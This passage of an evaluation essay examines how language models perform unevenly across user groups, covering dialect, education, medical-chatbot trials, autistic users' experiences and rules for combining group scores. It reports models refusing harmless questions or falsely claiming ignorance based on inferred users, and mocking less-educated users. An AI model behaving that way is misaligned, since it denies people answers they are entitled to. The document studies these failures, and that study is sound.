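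The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, so a patient who writes informally may be more likely to make a needless trip to a clinic than to miss treatment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also reports that models change treatment advice with gender and writing style more than clinicians do. *Sense and Sensitivity* is recent, but the models in it are old, so its results may not hold for current ones.

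In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a smaller but widespread effect for people writing in a second language. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help, such as drafting a message or improving a text, into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Raising one aspect of fluency by one level out of four improved the answers by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while making a model ten times larger improved them by about 0.21 points.

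The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but their answers were worse when the request had poor spelling and punctuation. They also tended to reproduce a request's weak organization and limited vocabulary, which doesn't help someone who wants a better-written email. Part of the effect may be unavoidable. Content, which includes how fully the user develops an idea, was one of the most influential aspects, and a vague request gives any writer less to work with. Grammar mattered little, and when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with human raters' grades.

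### Possible causes

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. Training on the ratings might also lead it to refuse to answer such users, to avoid misleading them. The clearest test would compare the same model before and after this stage of training. If the ratings cause the gap, it should appear or grow only afterward.

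Yang's results suggest that dialect problems begin before models are trained on human ratings. Nine models trained only on text were all worse at predicting African American English than standard English. Yang also examined ten reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then guide a chatbot's training. Eight had a measurable preference between the two varieties, but it varied by subject. On average they favored standard English in programming problems and the dialect in logic and planning. Such inconsistent preferences are unlikely to be the main cause of a gap that appears across subjects, but they would not reliably correct it either.

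Tokenizers do not seem to be the main cause. When Yang made models read the text one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. A likely source is therefore what the models learned from their data. Training two otherwise identical models, one with much more text in the dialect, would test this directly. Yang did not train any models, so these experiments cannot show exactly where in training the gap arises.

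Another possible cause is that models adapt their answers to the user. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that all four models tested gave simpler explanations to students from low-income families, in both India and the United States. Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. A simpler explanation can help a beginner, but income is a poor guide to what a student can understand.

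Evaluators can distinguish tailoring from error by scoring an answer's correctness separately from its reading difficulty. On TriviaQA, Sonnet 3.5 used simpler language and more examples for users with a low reading level, and its answers were about as accurate as those it gave advanced readers, so tailoring does not have to reduce accuracy. Tailoring also cannot justify Claude's lower accuracy for some users in the MIT study, because the correct answer to a science exam question is the same for everyone.

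Some failures may have little to do with prejudice. Irrelevant information often distracts language models, which would explain why a highly educated user's biography lowered Llama 3's score so much. A model may also mistake the user's biography for a role to play, since people often begin requests by telling a chatbot to act as a character. Akpinar and colleagues found 35 cases of this mistake in a sample of 2,000. The same mistake could account for some of Claude's mockery, such as a reply about inflation that described life in "my village". Evaluators can check for distraction by adding equally long biographies of several kinds of people. The problem is distraction if all the biographies reduce accuracy equally, but if only some do, the model is reacting to who the person is.

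### Missing ability or unwillingness to use it

In the MIT study, Claude gave correct answers to some people and withheld them from others. Kabbara told MIT News that the model "clearly knows the correct answer". His claim is convincing for the question about nuclear bombs but less certain for any single wrong choice, because a model that is guessing may be right once and wrong the next time. But guessing cannot explain the overall drop for the less educated Iranian, about 263 additional failures on 1,000 questions.

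One reading is that the system's ability is intact and the fault lies in its disposition, or what it tends to do. A doctor who is curt with poor patients doesn't know any less medicine. Akpinar and colleagues provide good evidence for this reading. They analyzed 2,000 cases in which a random description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, and in 229 it withheld information because of what it inferred about the user's intentions. In one case, a model refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, although it had correctly answered "Greece" when the question came without a description.

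Random descriptions changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its original level, but by only 0.3% when the model was also told to act as an objective question-answering assistant. This short instruction contained no facts about the questions, so the model must already have been able to answer about as well with the descriptions as without them.

On the other reading, answering reliably is part of the ability. To help the woman with her deposit, a system has to recognize that the law doesn't depend on her schooling. A student who can solve an equation only when nobody mentions fishing hasn't fully mastered equations. Even with the instruction, Sonnet 3 lost 58% of its original accuracy on SimpleQA. The comparison with the doctor fails here, because a doctor could treat the patient properly when told to.

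One practical way to decide between the readings is to check what it takes to get the right answer for the same person. If a brief instruction is enough, the system has the ability but fails to use it. If only retraining works, the system in its present form lacks the ability, even if it answers other people correctly. By this test, most of the refusals and false claims of ignorance in newer models look like failures to use an ability the models already have.

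The dialect gap looks more like a lack of ability. Users in those tests did not describe themselves, and the models rarely had a reason to refuse a mathematics problem. Letting GPT-5.5 reason greatly improved its scores in both varieties but left most of the gap. Evaluators could ask a model to restate each problem in standard English before solving it. If that closed the gap, the model would have the language and reasoning skills it needed and would only be failing to combine them.

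The choice of reading affects what a test of generality has to include. Suppose a definition requires only that a system can answer science questions. On the disposition reading, Claude 3 Opus meets that requirement with its score of 95.6%, though its treatment of the less educated Iranian is a serious fault of a different kind. On the ability reading, 95.6% is its score for people who reveal nothing about themselves, and evaluators would have to repeat the test with different users before they could say how well it answers science questions. The disposition reading is more convincing where an instruction restores the answers. But the woman may not know she needs to give one, and a company selling the system cannot assume that she will.

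## Communication style, and correct answers people cannot use

The woman asking about her deposit could end up with the wrong answer even if she types in standard English, mentions nothing about herself and uses a system that answers legal questions accurately. She might leave out her move-out date because she doesn't realize it matters, or the system might list four rules without making clear which one applies to her. Either would be a use failure. The best evidence on such failures comes from medicine, where researchers have compared how models perform alone with how people perform when using them.

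### Medical advice with and without a user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema.

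Participants had to imagine they were the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups in 2024 and counted an answer as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

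| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a model. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. People who used a model chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

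Much of the loss occurred before the models suggested anything. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

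The rest of the loss came between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given them about 34% correct, so they could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

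The gap between the models' average of 94.9% alone and the users' score of about a third somewhat overstates what users lost. Naming one relevant condition was enough to be counted correct, so longer lists had an advantage. The course of action matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, and the gap in choosing it was only about 12 points. The participants were also acting out someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. But none of this explains why people with a chatbot named relevant conditions less often than people without one.

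Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot needs the same skill. When the participants left things out, part of the use failure was therefore the system's inability to draw out the missing facts. A test cannot detect this if it supplies every relevant fact at the start. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's vague worry and a question a clinician could work with the "preformulation gap". It argues that developers who cite scores on ready-made cases are implicitly claiming an ability that nobody has tested.

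### Predicting results without testing people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so developers want to predict the results from cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues tried two, and in the first they gave the models 236 exam questions about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

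They then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the real participants' scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related. The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

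*ChatBench* (2025) reports a similar problem with benchmark questions. People working with a model often scored higher than people alone but lower than the model alone. The model's score on a question correlated only weakly (about 0.26) with how much it helped a person answer that question. Even a formula that used both the model's score and the unaided person's score left most of the variation unexplained. Testing the model with free-text answers instead of single letters worked better, bringing its average score within about 10 percentage points of what people achieved with it.

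### Trained users and newer models

The Oxford-led experiment compares people with models, so its main result doesn't show whether some user groups do much worse than others. Trials with medical students and doctors give some idea of whether training helps, but their results conflict.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students who had a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model chose the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. By contrast, *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes a trial in which 50 physicians did not diagnose significantly better with a model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone.

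*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which teams with a language model were no faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies than teams without one. In 3 of 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose the wrong answer. Observers suspected badly worded prompts and too much trust in the model, but they did not measure either. Medical knowledge may help a person decide what to type and which suggestions to believe, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. A direct test of whether medical training helps would give the same cases and the same model to people with and without it.

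The models in the Oxford-led study are now several generations old. Newer models do better in some relevant ways, but the studies of them do not repeat the Oxford-led study's comparison between models alone and members of the public using them.

Part of the measured failure can come from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave health questions to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They averaged 63.6% in a constrained format and 70.1% with more natural wording. One of the structured prompts requires a single-letter answer even if the model would normally ask for more information, which is what the Oxford participants needed it to do.

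*PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect missing or uncertain information when sorting reports of patient safety events. GPT-5 scored 97.0% on complete reports and 88.7% on those with missing information, but only 7.8% on uncertain ones, which it should have passed on for further review. GPT-5.5 scored 97.8%, 91.9% and 66.5% respectively. The ability to recognize uncertain cases, which matters a great deal to users, can therefore improve greatly while the score on complete reports hardly changes. These figures are only indirect evidence about use failures, because sorting reports is different from talking to a worried patient.

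A chatbot can also take over the medical interview. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians who watched every conversation never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show that patients understood more or made better decisions.

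### The double empathy problem

Communication style can also keep a person from using a good answer. The clearest discussion of this concerns neurodivergent people, whose thinking, attention or communication differs from what most people consider typical. The term covers autistic people and those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), among others. Other people are called neurotypical.

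Psychologists have often attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to the autistic person's supposed lack of theory of mind. Damian Milton's *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) rejects this explanation. Milton argues that people create the meaning of a social situation together, so there is no fixed set of rules that one person reads correctly and another misreads. Neurotypical people are also often badly wrong about what an autistic person thinks or feels. Milton calls this the "double empathy problem" and defines it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", meaning that the problem lies in the interaction and both people experience it.

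A breakdown in communication between autistic and neurotypical people is unusual for the neurotypical person, who can explain it away by deciding that something is wrong with the other person, but it happens to the autistic person all the time. Milton suggests that many autistic people have come to understand neurotypical society better than neurotypical people understand them, because they need to get by in that society and neurotypical people have no comparable need.

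Experiments support part of this account. *The social self* reviews one in which autistic pairs passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic pairs, while mixed pairs did worse and had lower rapport. A follow-up used a larger and more diverse sample, and its results differed somewhat. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) reports that autistic people communicated differently but just as successfully. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) adds that mixed pairs had lower rapport, and that rapport was better when people knew whether their partner was autistic. Both experiments found lower rapport in mixed pairs, so that is a safer conclusion than a loss of information.

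*Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review of the research, reports that non-autistic pairs have higher rapport when they use more eye contact and small responses such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs have higher rapport when they use less of both. If chatbots' friendly phrases work similarly, the same phrase could put one user at ease and irritate another.

Milton's theory applies to chatbots only by analogy, since it describes two people who each have a social life and a point of view. But a model trained mostly on neurotypical people's writing could make the same wrong guesses about autistic users as neurotypical people do. If the model doesn't adjust, the user has to do all the adapting.

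### Autistic people's experience with chatbots

Many autistic people like chatbots, and some prefer them to a human helper. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic people to discuss their social difficulties at work with two chat partners, a chatbot based on GPT-4 and a person pretending to be a chatbot. Nine preferred the real chatbot and wanted to keep using it. They valued being able to ask questions without fear of consequences. Many had previously relied on friends and family despite having been hurt by them.

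A job coach who specializes in neurodivergent workers was less impressed and thought the chatbot made unfounded assumptions, including that the user was neurotypical. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) gives an example in which someone asked how to make friends and the chatbot suggested walking up to people and talking to them, which an autistic person may find very uncomfortable. The study had a small sample and compared the chatbot with a stranger in a text chat, so it doesn't show that autistic people would prefer a chatbot to a good coach.

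Text itself may be part of the attraction. *TwIPS* (2024) cites a study of 245 autistic adults who, on average, preferred email and text messages to talking face to face.

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some asked ChatGPT to explain ambiguous messages or soften blunt ones. One person, overwhelmed at a public pool, typed a few words to it and said the reply helped. Others used it to get started on a task when they felt stuck. *Transforming Perceptions* (Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of help a "cognitive copilot", but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how well such help works.

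Several also wrote that they did not have to mask, meaning hide their autistic traits to fit in. But another user had started running every email through ChatGPT and described the result as "the ultimate masking", because other people were now dealing with an algorithm. Some warned that ChatGPT agreed too readily with users' suggestions, including a self-diagnosis. The posts show a wide range of experiences, but they can't show how common each one is, because people who post about ChatGPT may be unusually pleased or annoyed with it.

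Even for one person, a chatbot's benefit can depend on the situation. A participant in *The Typing Cure* (2024), a study of chatbots for mental health support, called ChatGPT excellent for ADHD and for help when stuck on tasks, but saw little reason to use it when autism symptoms made emotions hard to manage.

### Small talk and "human-like" design

In the essay *Whose Human?* (2026), John Derrick, who uses GPT, Claude and Gemini every day, argues that companies trying to make their models "more human" are in practice making them more neurotypical. He complains that GPT asks questions he didn't want and validates his feelings before it answers. He told Claude to leave out pleasantries, but says it gradually went back to them. Gemini suited him best because it was direct and structured, though he expected it to become chattier too. In his view, chatbots were one of the few places where autistic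 people did not have to mask, and this is now changing.

Derrick's essay is good evidence of how this style can feel to a user who dislikes it, but weak evidence of how common the problem is, because he gives no transcripts or counts. He also offers no data for his belief that autistic people are especially numerous among heavy users of AI. Researchers could easily test his claim that instructions wear off. They could ask several models to omit pleasantries, count how many appear in the first, twentieth and fiftieth replies, and compare the results with conversations without that instruction.

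Other autistic people agree with him only in part. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, interviewed 11 autistic adults about chatbots' advice. Many liked specific, practical suggestions, and one described the standard answers as "word vomit". But one who found a chatbot reply pathologizing also said "little comfort words aren't horrible", and another objected to a reply so cold that it seemed to treat the user as an emotionless alien. A single "autistic style" would therefore fail some autistic users as well.

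### A disliked manner and a failed task

Derrick writes that he gets fed up with GPT "not because it is wrong". So by his account, he usually gets what he asked for but dislikes how GPT delivers it. This is a real problem, but it is different from the failure of the Oxford participants, who often ended up with the wrong answer.

How much people like a system is a poor guide to whether it works for them. Nine of Jang and colleagues' participants liked the chatbot, but someone who can't bring themselves to approach strangers can't act on advice to do so. Derrick disliked answers that were correct. A satisfaction survey would show the nine as well served and Derrick as badly served, even if he completed every task and they did not.

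Researchers could distinguish a problem of manner from a use failure by writing each correct answer in a chatty version and a direct one, then randomly assigning the versions to autistic and non-autistic people. Participants would use the answer to complete a task, such as deciding which document to send to a landlord. If autistic people liked the chatty version less but made the right decision just as often and as quickly, the problem would be one of manner. If they made more mistakes or gave up more often with the chatty version, it would be a use failure.

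The difference is less clear when style is part of the task. The person who ran every email through ChatGPT got messages that worked well at the office but did not sound like their own writing, so whether the system succeeded depends on what the person wanted. An irritating answer can also fail by making someone stop reading before the important sentence, and a little irritation may be enough to stop a person who is already exhausted by masking.

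### The one-line remedy

If a user writes "Be direct and leave out the small talk" and the system does so from then on, that is real evidence of generality. The system can write in more than one style and can change its behavior in response to a single sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues award a point for remembering this kind of preference. A problem that a brief instruction solves lies in the system's default behavior, as with the newer models' refusals.

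But the user still has to recognize the problem, guess that an instruction might help, find the right words and, if Derrick is right, repeat them. Someone who uses three models a day can manage this. It is harder for the Oxford participants, who could not have told a model to ask about a particular symptom because they didn't know that the symptom mattered. A general request such as "Ask me questions before you answer" might have helped them, but to think of it they would have needed to know that the model lacked information.

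An instruction can also change more than the user intended. Some autistic people tell a chatbot that they are autistic, hoping for more suitable advice. Wohn and colleagues tested the effect by collecting 345,000 answers from six models to questions such as whether to join coworkers for drinks. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 15.5% of the time when the user did not mention autism and 74.4% of the time when they did. Across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average. Some interviewees found such caution supportive, while others found it infantilizing.

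These were older or smaller models, so the size of the effect may have changed. The result is still a good reason to ask for a style directly instead of naming a diagnosis and leaving the model to infer the style. One interviewee suggested describing relevant traits, and another recommended asking the same question with and without mentioning autism. These methods give the user more control but take more work.

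Who supplies the instruction matters a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests models with and without a short instruction for people seeking medical care, and checks whether the models ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans. If a company builds such an instruction into its product, every patient benefits without having to know about it.

Settings can reduce the burden without removing it. Derrick wants companies to offer conversational, direct and minimal styles at sign-up, and some of the people Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted a menu where they could enter their traits. But Wohn and colleagues warn that people who need help may not know what kind they want. *NeuroBridge* (2025) gives some of the work to neurotypical people, using AI to teach them to understand autistic ways of communicating.

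Evaluators could measure how much work a system leaves to its users by testing it twice with each user group, once as it comes and once with the best short instruction the evaluators can find. If a group's score rises from 60% to 90%, that 30-point gain depends on someone knowing to type the instruction.

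## Combining results across groups: average, lowest score or threshold

Testing a system separately with each user group gives evaluators a list of scores. With the same scores, the system can pass under one rule for combining them and fail under another.

### One set of results under five rules

A population-weighted average counts every person equally, so large groups dominate it. An equal-weight average counts every group equally, whatever its size. The lowest group score is the result for the group that does worst. A threshold rule sets a minimum score and gives the share of people or groups that reach it.

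Suppose a voice assistant has a billion users. Speakers of the standard variety make up 99% of them, and the assistant answers 98% of their requests correctly. The other 1% speak the same dialect as the woman asking about her deposit, and the assistant answers 40% of their requests correctly.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted average | 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 40% | 97.42% |
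| Equal-weight average | (98% + 40%) ÷ 2 | 69% |
| Lowest group score | the smaller of 98% and 40% | 40% |
| Share of people above an 80% threshold | standard speakers only | 99% |
| Share of groups above an 80% threshold | one of two | 50% |

An evaluator who requires at least 90% would pass the assistant on the weighted average and the share of people, but fail it on the other three measures.

There are 10 million dialect speakers. If every user makes one request, they get 6 million wrong answers and everyone else gets 19.8 million, so 1% of users get 23% of the wrong answers. The weighted average gives a developer little reason to fix this. Raising the dialect speakers' score from 40% to 98% would add only 0.58 points to the average, and raising everyone else's score from 98% to about 98.6% would add just as much.

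The weighted average is still the right measure of how likely the assistant is to answer a randomly chosen user correctly. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a weighted average too, over environments instead of people. The weighted average also doesn't depend on how evaluators divide people into groups. If they split the standard speakers into nine regional groups that each score 98%, the equal-weight average rises from 69% to 92.2% and the share of groups above the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, although no user gets a better answer.

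### Counting speakers or counting languages

Researchers who compare language technology across the world face the same choice of weights. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) gives each language a weight proportional to n^τ, where n is its number of speakers. Setting τ to 1 counts every speaker equally, setting it to 0 counts every language equally, and values in between are compromises. For the voice assistant, τ = 0.5 gives the dialect about 9% of the weight and produces an average of 92.7%.

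Most of the technologies studied scored substantially higher when results were weighted by number of speakers than when every language counted equally. The weighting also changed which languages a developer should improve first. Weighting by speakers favored Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well. Counting languages equally favored those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. A balance between the two favored languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor support. The scores are from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models.

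*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, weights each language by its number of speakers because it aims to measure the benefit to all speakers. *GlobalBench* (2023) reports both this average and one that weights every language equally, so readers can see how much the result depends on the weights. It gives a score of zero to any language without test data, so a low equal-weight average can mean that nobody has tested a system in most languages. It also reports an index of inequality, which is 0 when performance is the same in every language and 1 when only one language has any support. This index needs to be reported with an average, because a system that failed everyone equally would also score 0.

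### Rules between the average and the lowest score

An ordinary average lets a high score make up for a low one, which the lowest-score rule doesn't allow. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of averages that lie between these extremes. One is the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. For the voice assistant, it is √(98 × 40), or 62.6%. The harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, is 56.8%.

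Fourati applies these averages to abilities instead of user groups, using GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. The arithmetic mean is 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. The drop is mainly due to GPT-5's zero for storing new memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, which gives the 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%, so the exact figure means little.

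Fourati rejects the lowest score as a practical measure because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. Fourati instead proposes averaging the results over the range from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. Applying any of these formulas to user groups still requires choosing how much weight each group gets. Weighting the voice assistant's two groups by population gives a geometric mean of 97.1%, almost the same as the ordinary weighted average.

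*Inquesto Score* (2026), a test of voice agents, shows how much the rule for combining scores can matter. The worst-served speaker group scored up to 15.3 points below the reference voice. The test's diagnostic scores include the result for the worst speaker group. Combining the diagnostic scores by arithmetic mean would have lowered the agents' overall results by 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the geometric mean and 6.9 for the minimum. The current version uses none of these three rules. The test's four speaker groups are American and British women and men, so it can't detect a failure that affects only speakers of a minority dialect.

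### Why the lowest score is unstable

If the lowest score is to decide whether a system is general, evaluators need a reliable way to measure that score. This is hard because people belong to many groups at once. Ten yes/no traits, such as whether someone stutters or speaks a particular dialect, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with 2,592 groups, formed by combining three yes/no traits with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Evaluators can't ignore the combinations, because a system may work for people with either of two traits but fail people with both.

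Most of these groups will be small in any test, and small samples produce extreme scores by chance. Suppose a system answers 90% of requests correctly for each of the 1,024 groups, and evaluators test ten requests per group. There is an 81% chance that at least one group will score 50% or lower. Even with 100 requests per group, the lowest score will probably be 80% or less. An evaluator who looked only at the lowest score would wrongly report that the system seriously fails one of the groups.

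The group that does worst can also change from one sample to the next. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from CivilComments, a collection of online comments sorted by the identities they mention. The group that had originally done worst came last in fewer than half of the new samples, so a developer who concentrated on improving results for that group might have chosen the wrong one.

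*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found that other common measures of the gaps between groups are also too high on average, because they include random variation as well as real differences. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) compared 24 groups and found that the worst-served group did worse than the average group for every model, subject and measure. Some group will almost always be below average, so only the size of the gap is informative, and part of that may be due to chance.

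Dividing a group can never raise the lowest score, because at least one part must score no higher than the whole. Dividing also has no natural stopping point, since evaluators can split dialect speakers by age, then by region, then by schooling, until each group is one person. If each person asks one question, a single mistake by the system makes the lowest score 0%.

### Ways to stabilize it

One remedy is to set a minimum group size. *meval* (2025), a set of software tools for comparing groups, lets evaluators do this and limit how many traits they combine. But small groups then disappear from the results. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required 100 examples per group, which left many gaps in its table of combined groups. In a representative test of 2,000 users, the roughly 20 dialect speakers would drop out, so the report would omit the failure even though the system would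 still fail them. Evaluators can avoid this by recruiting extra people from small groups.

Evaluators can also use a statistical model to estimate performance for all the groups together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this and reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. That is better than merging unrelated small groups into "other", which the paper describes as common practice. But a model that relies on general patterns could hide a failure unique to one combination of traits.

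**Confidence intervals.** Evaluators can report a range for each group instead of a single number. Himmelreich and colleagues use a standard formula for a group with score m and n observations:

m ± 1.64 × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ n)

If the assistant correctly answers 40% of 25 requests in the dialect, the range is 24% to 56%. All of it is below 80%, so even this small test shows that the group misses the threshold. If another group scores 70% on ten requests, its range is 46% to 94%, which includes 80%, so we can't tell from the test whether that group meets the threshold.

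Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to handle such uncertain cases. An optimist passes the system unless the evidence shows that some group falls below the threshold. A pessimist passes it only if the evidence shows that every group is above it. The optimist's rule can reward a company for not testing small groups, since nobody can prove a failure without data. The pessimist's rule suits a public claim that a system is general better, because the company making the claim can collect more data.

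Both rules need a correction when there are many groups. Each comparison has about a 5% chance of a false alarm for a group exactly at the threshold, so 1,024 comparisons could produce about 50 false alarms. The simple formula also fails for tiny groups, since one correct answer from one person gives a score of 100% with no uncertainty.

If evaluators name the groups before they see the results, they can't search for a division that makes a system look especially good or bad. But tests of fixed groups can miss failures in combinations of those groups, a problem Kearns and colleagues call "fairness gerrymandering" (*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, 2017). Suppose a system answers 98% of requests correctly for young women and older men but only 60% for young men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, then women, men, young people and older people all score 79%, and testing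 each trait separately shows no gap. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making systems fairer often pass such single-trait tests while large gaps remain between combined groups.

Kearns and colleagues check many combinations but multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so that noisy scores from small groups don't decide the result. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. In the voice assistant example, the dialect speakers' score is 57.42 points below the average, but multiplying by their 1% share reduces the gap to 0.57 points, so the assistant would pass a test that allows a weighted gap of one point. If the evaluators recruited enough dialect speakers to make up 2% of the sample, the weighted gap would rise to 1.14 points and the same assistant would fail, so a company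 that wanted to pass would have a reason to recruit fewer of them.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) measures performance without naming groups. Evaluators choose a share of the population, such as the worst-served 5%, and estimate its average score. In the example, that 5% would be the dialect speakers and four times as many standard speakers, with an average of 86.4%. Evaluators could instead look for the smallest worst-served share that averages 80%, which here is about 3.2%. Choosing the share in advance prevents endless subdivision, but the result depends on the size chosen. With an 80% threshold, the assistant would pass if the share were 5% and fail if it were 1%.

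### Consistency across questions

The choice of rule also matters when evaluators combine a model's answers to several versions of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, and within each family the researchers changed names, clause order or picture details but kept the difficulty the same.

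They ran each question six times and used those runs to estimate how a model would do on 16 tries per family, four for each question. The table shows results for a few of the models under three rules.

| Model | At least one of 16 tries correct | Single try | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
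| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. The stricter rule also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter rule.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a success rate of 97.8%. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It does much better than that because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Similarly, an average success rate of 98% across people could mean that everyone occasionally gets a bad answer, or that a few people nearly always do.

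These results probably understate how consistent the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly. Human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each rater tried a question only once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how a person would score under the stricter rule.

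*Humanity's First Exam* varies the questions but not the people who ask them. A model could answer correctly on all 16 tries in every family and still fail to understand the woman's dialect. Evaluators could adapt the method by building each family from a single request, worded as four different people would say it. These variations would be much like the changes permitted in Majumdar's robustness condition.

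### Degrees of generality

A yes/no verdict needs a cutoff as well as a combination rule. With a cutoff of 90%, a system that scores 89.9% is not general and one that scores 90.1% is, although hardly any user would notice the difference. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". It proposes five levels, with a zero level for a system that can't do anything in any domain.

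| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single specialty | One task, such as one game | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| 2. Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 3. Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in different domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4. Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human mental work | None |
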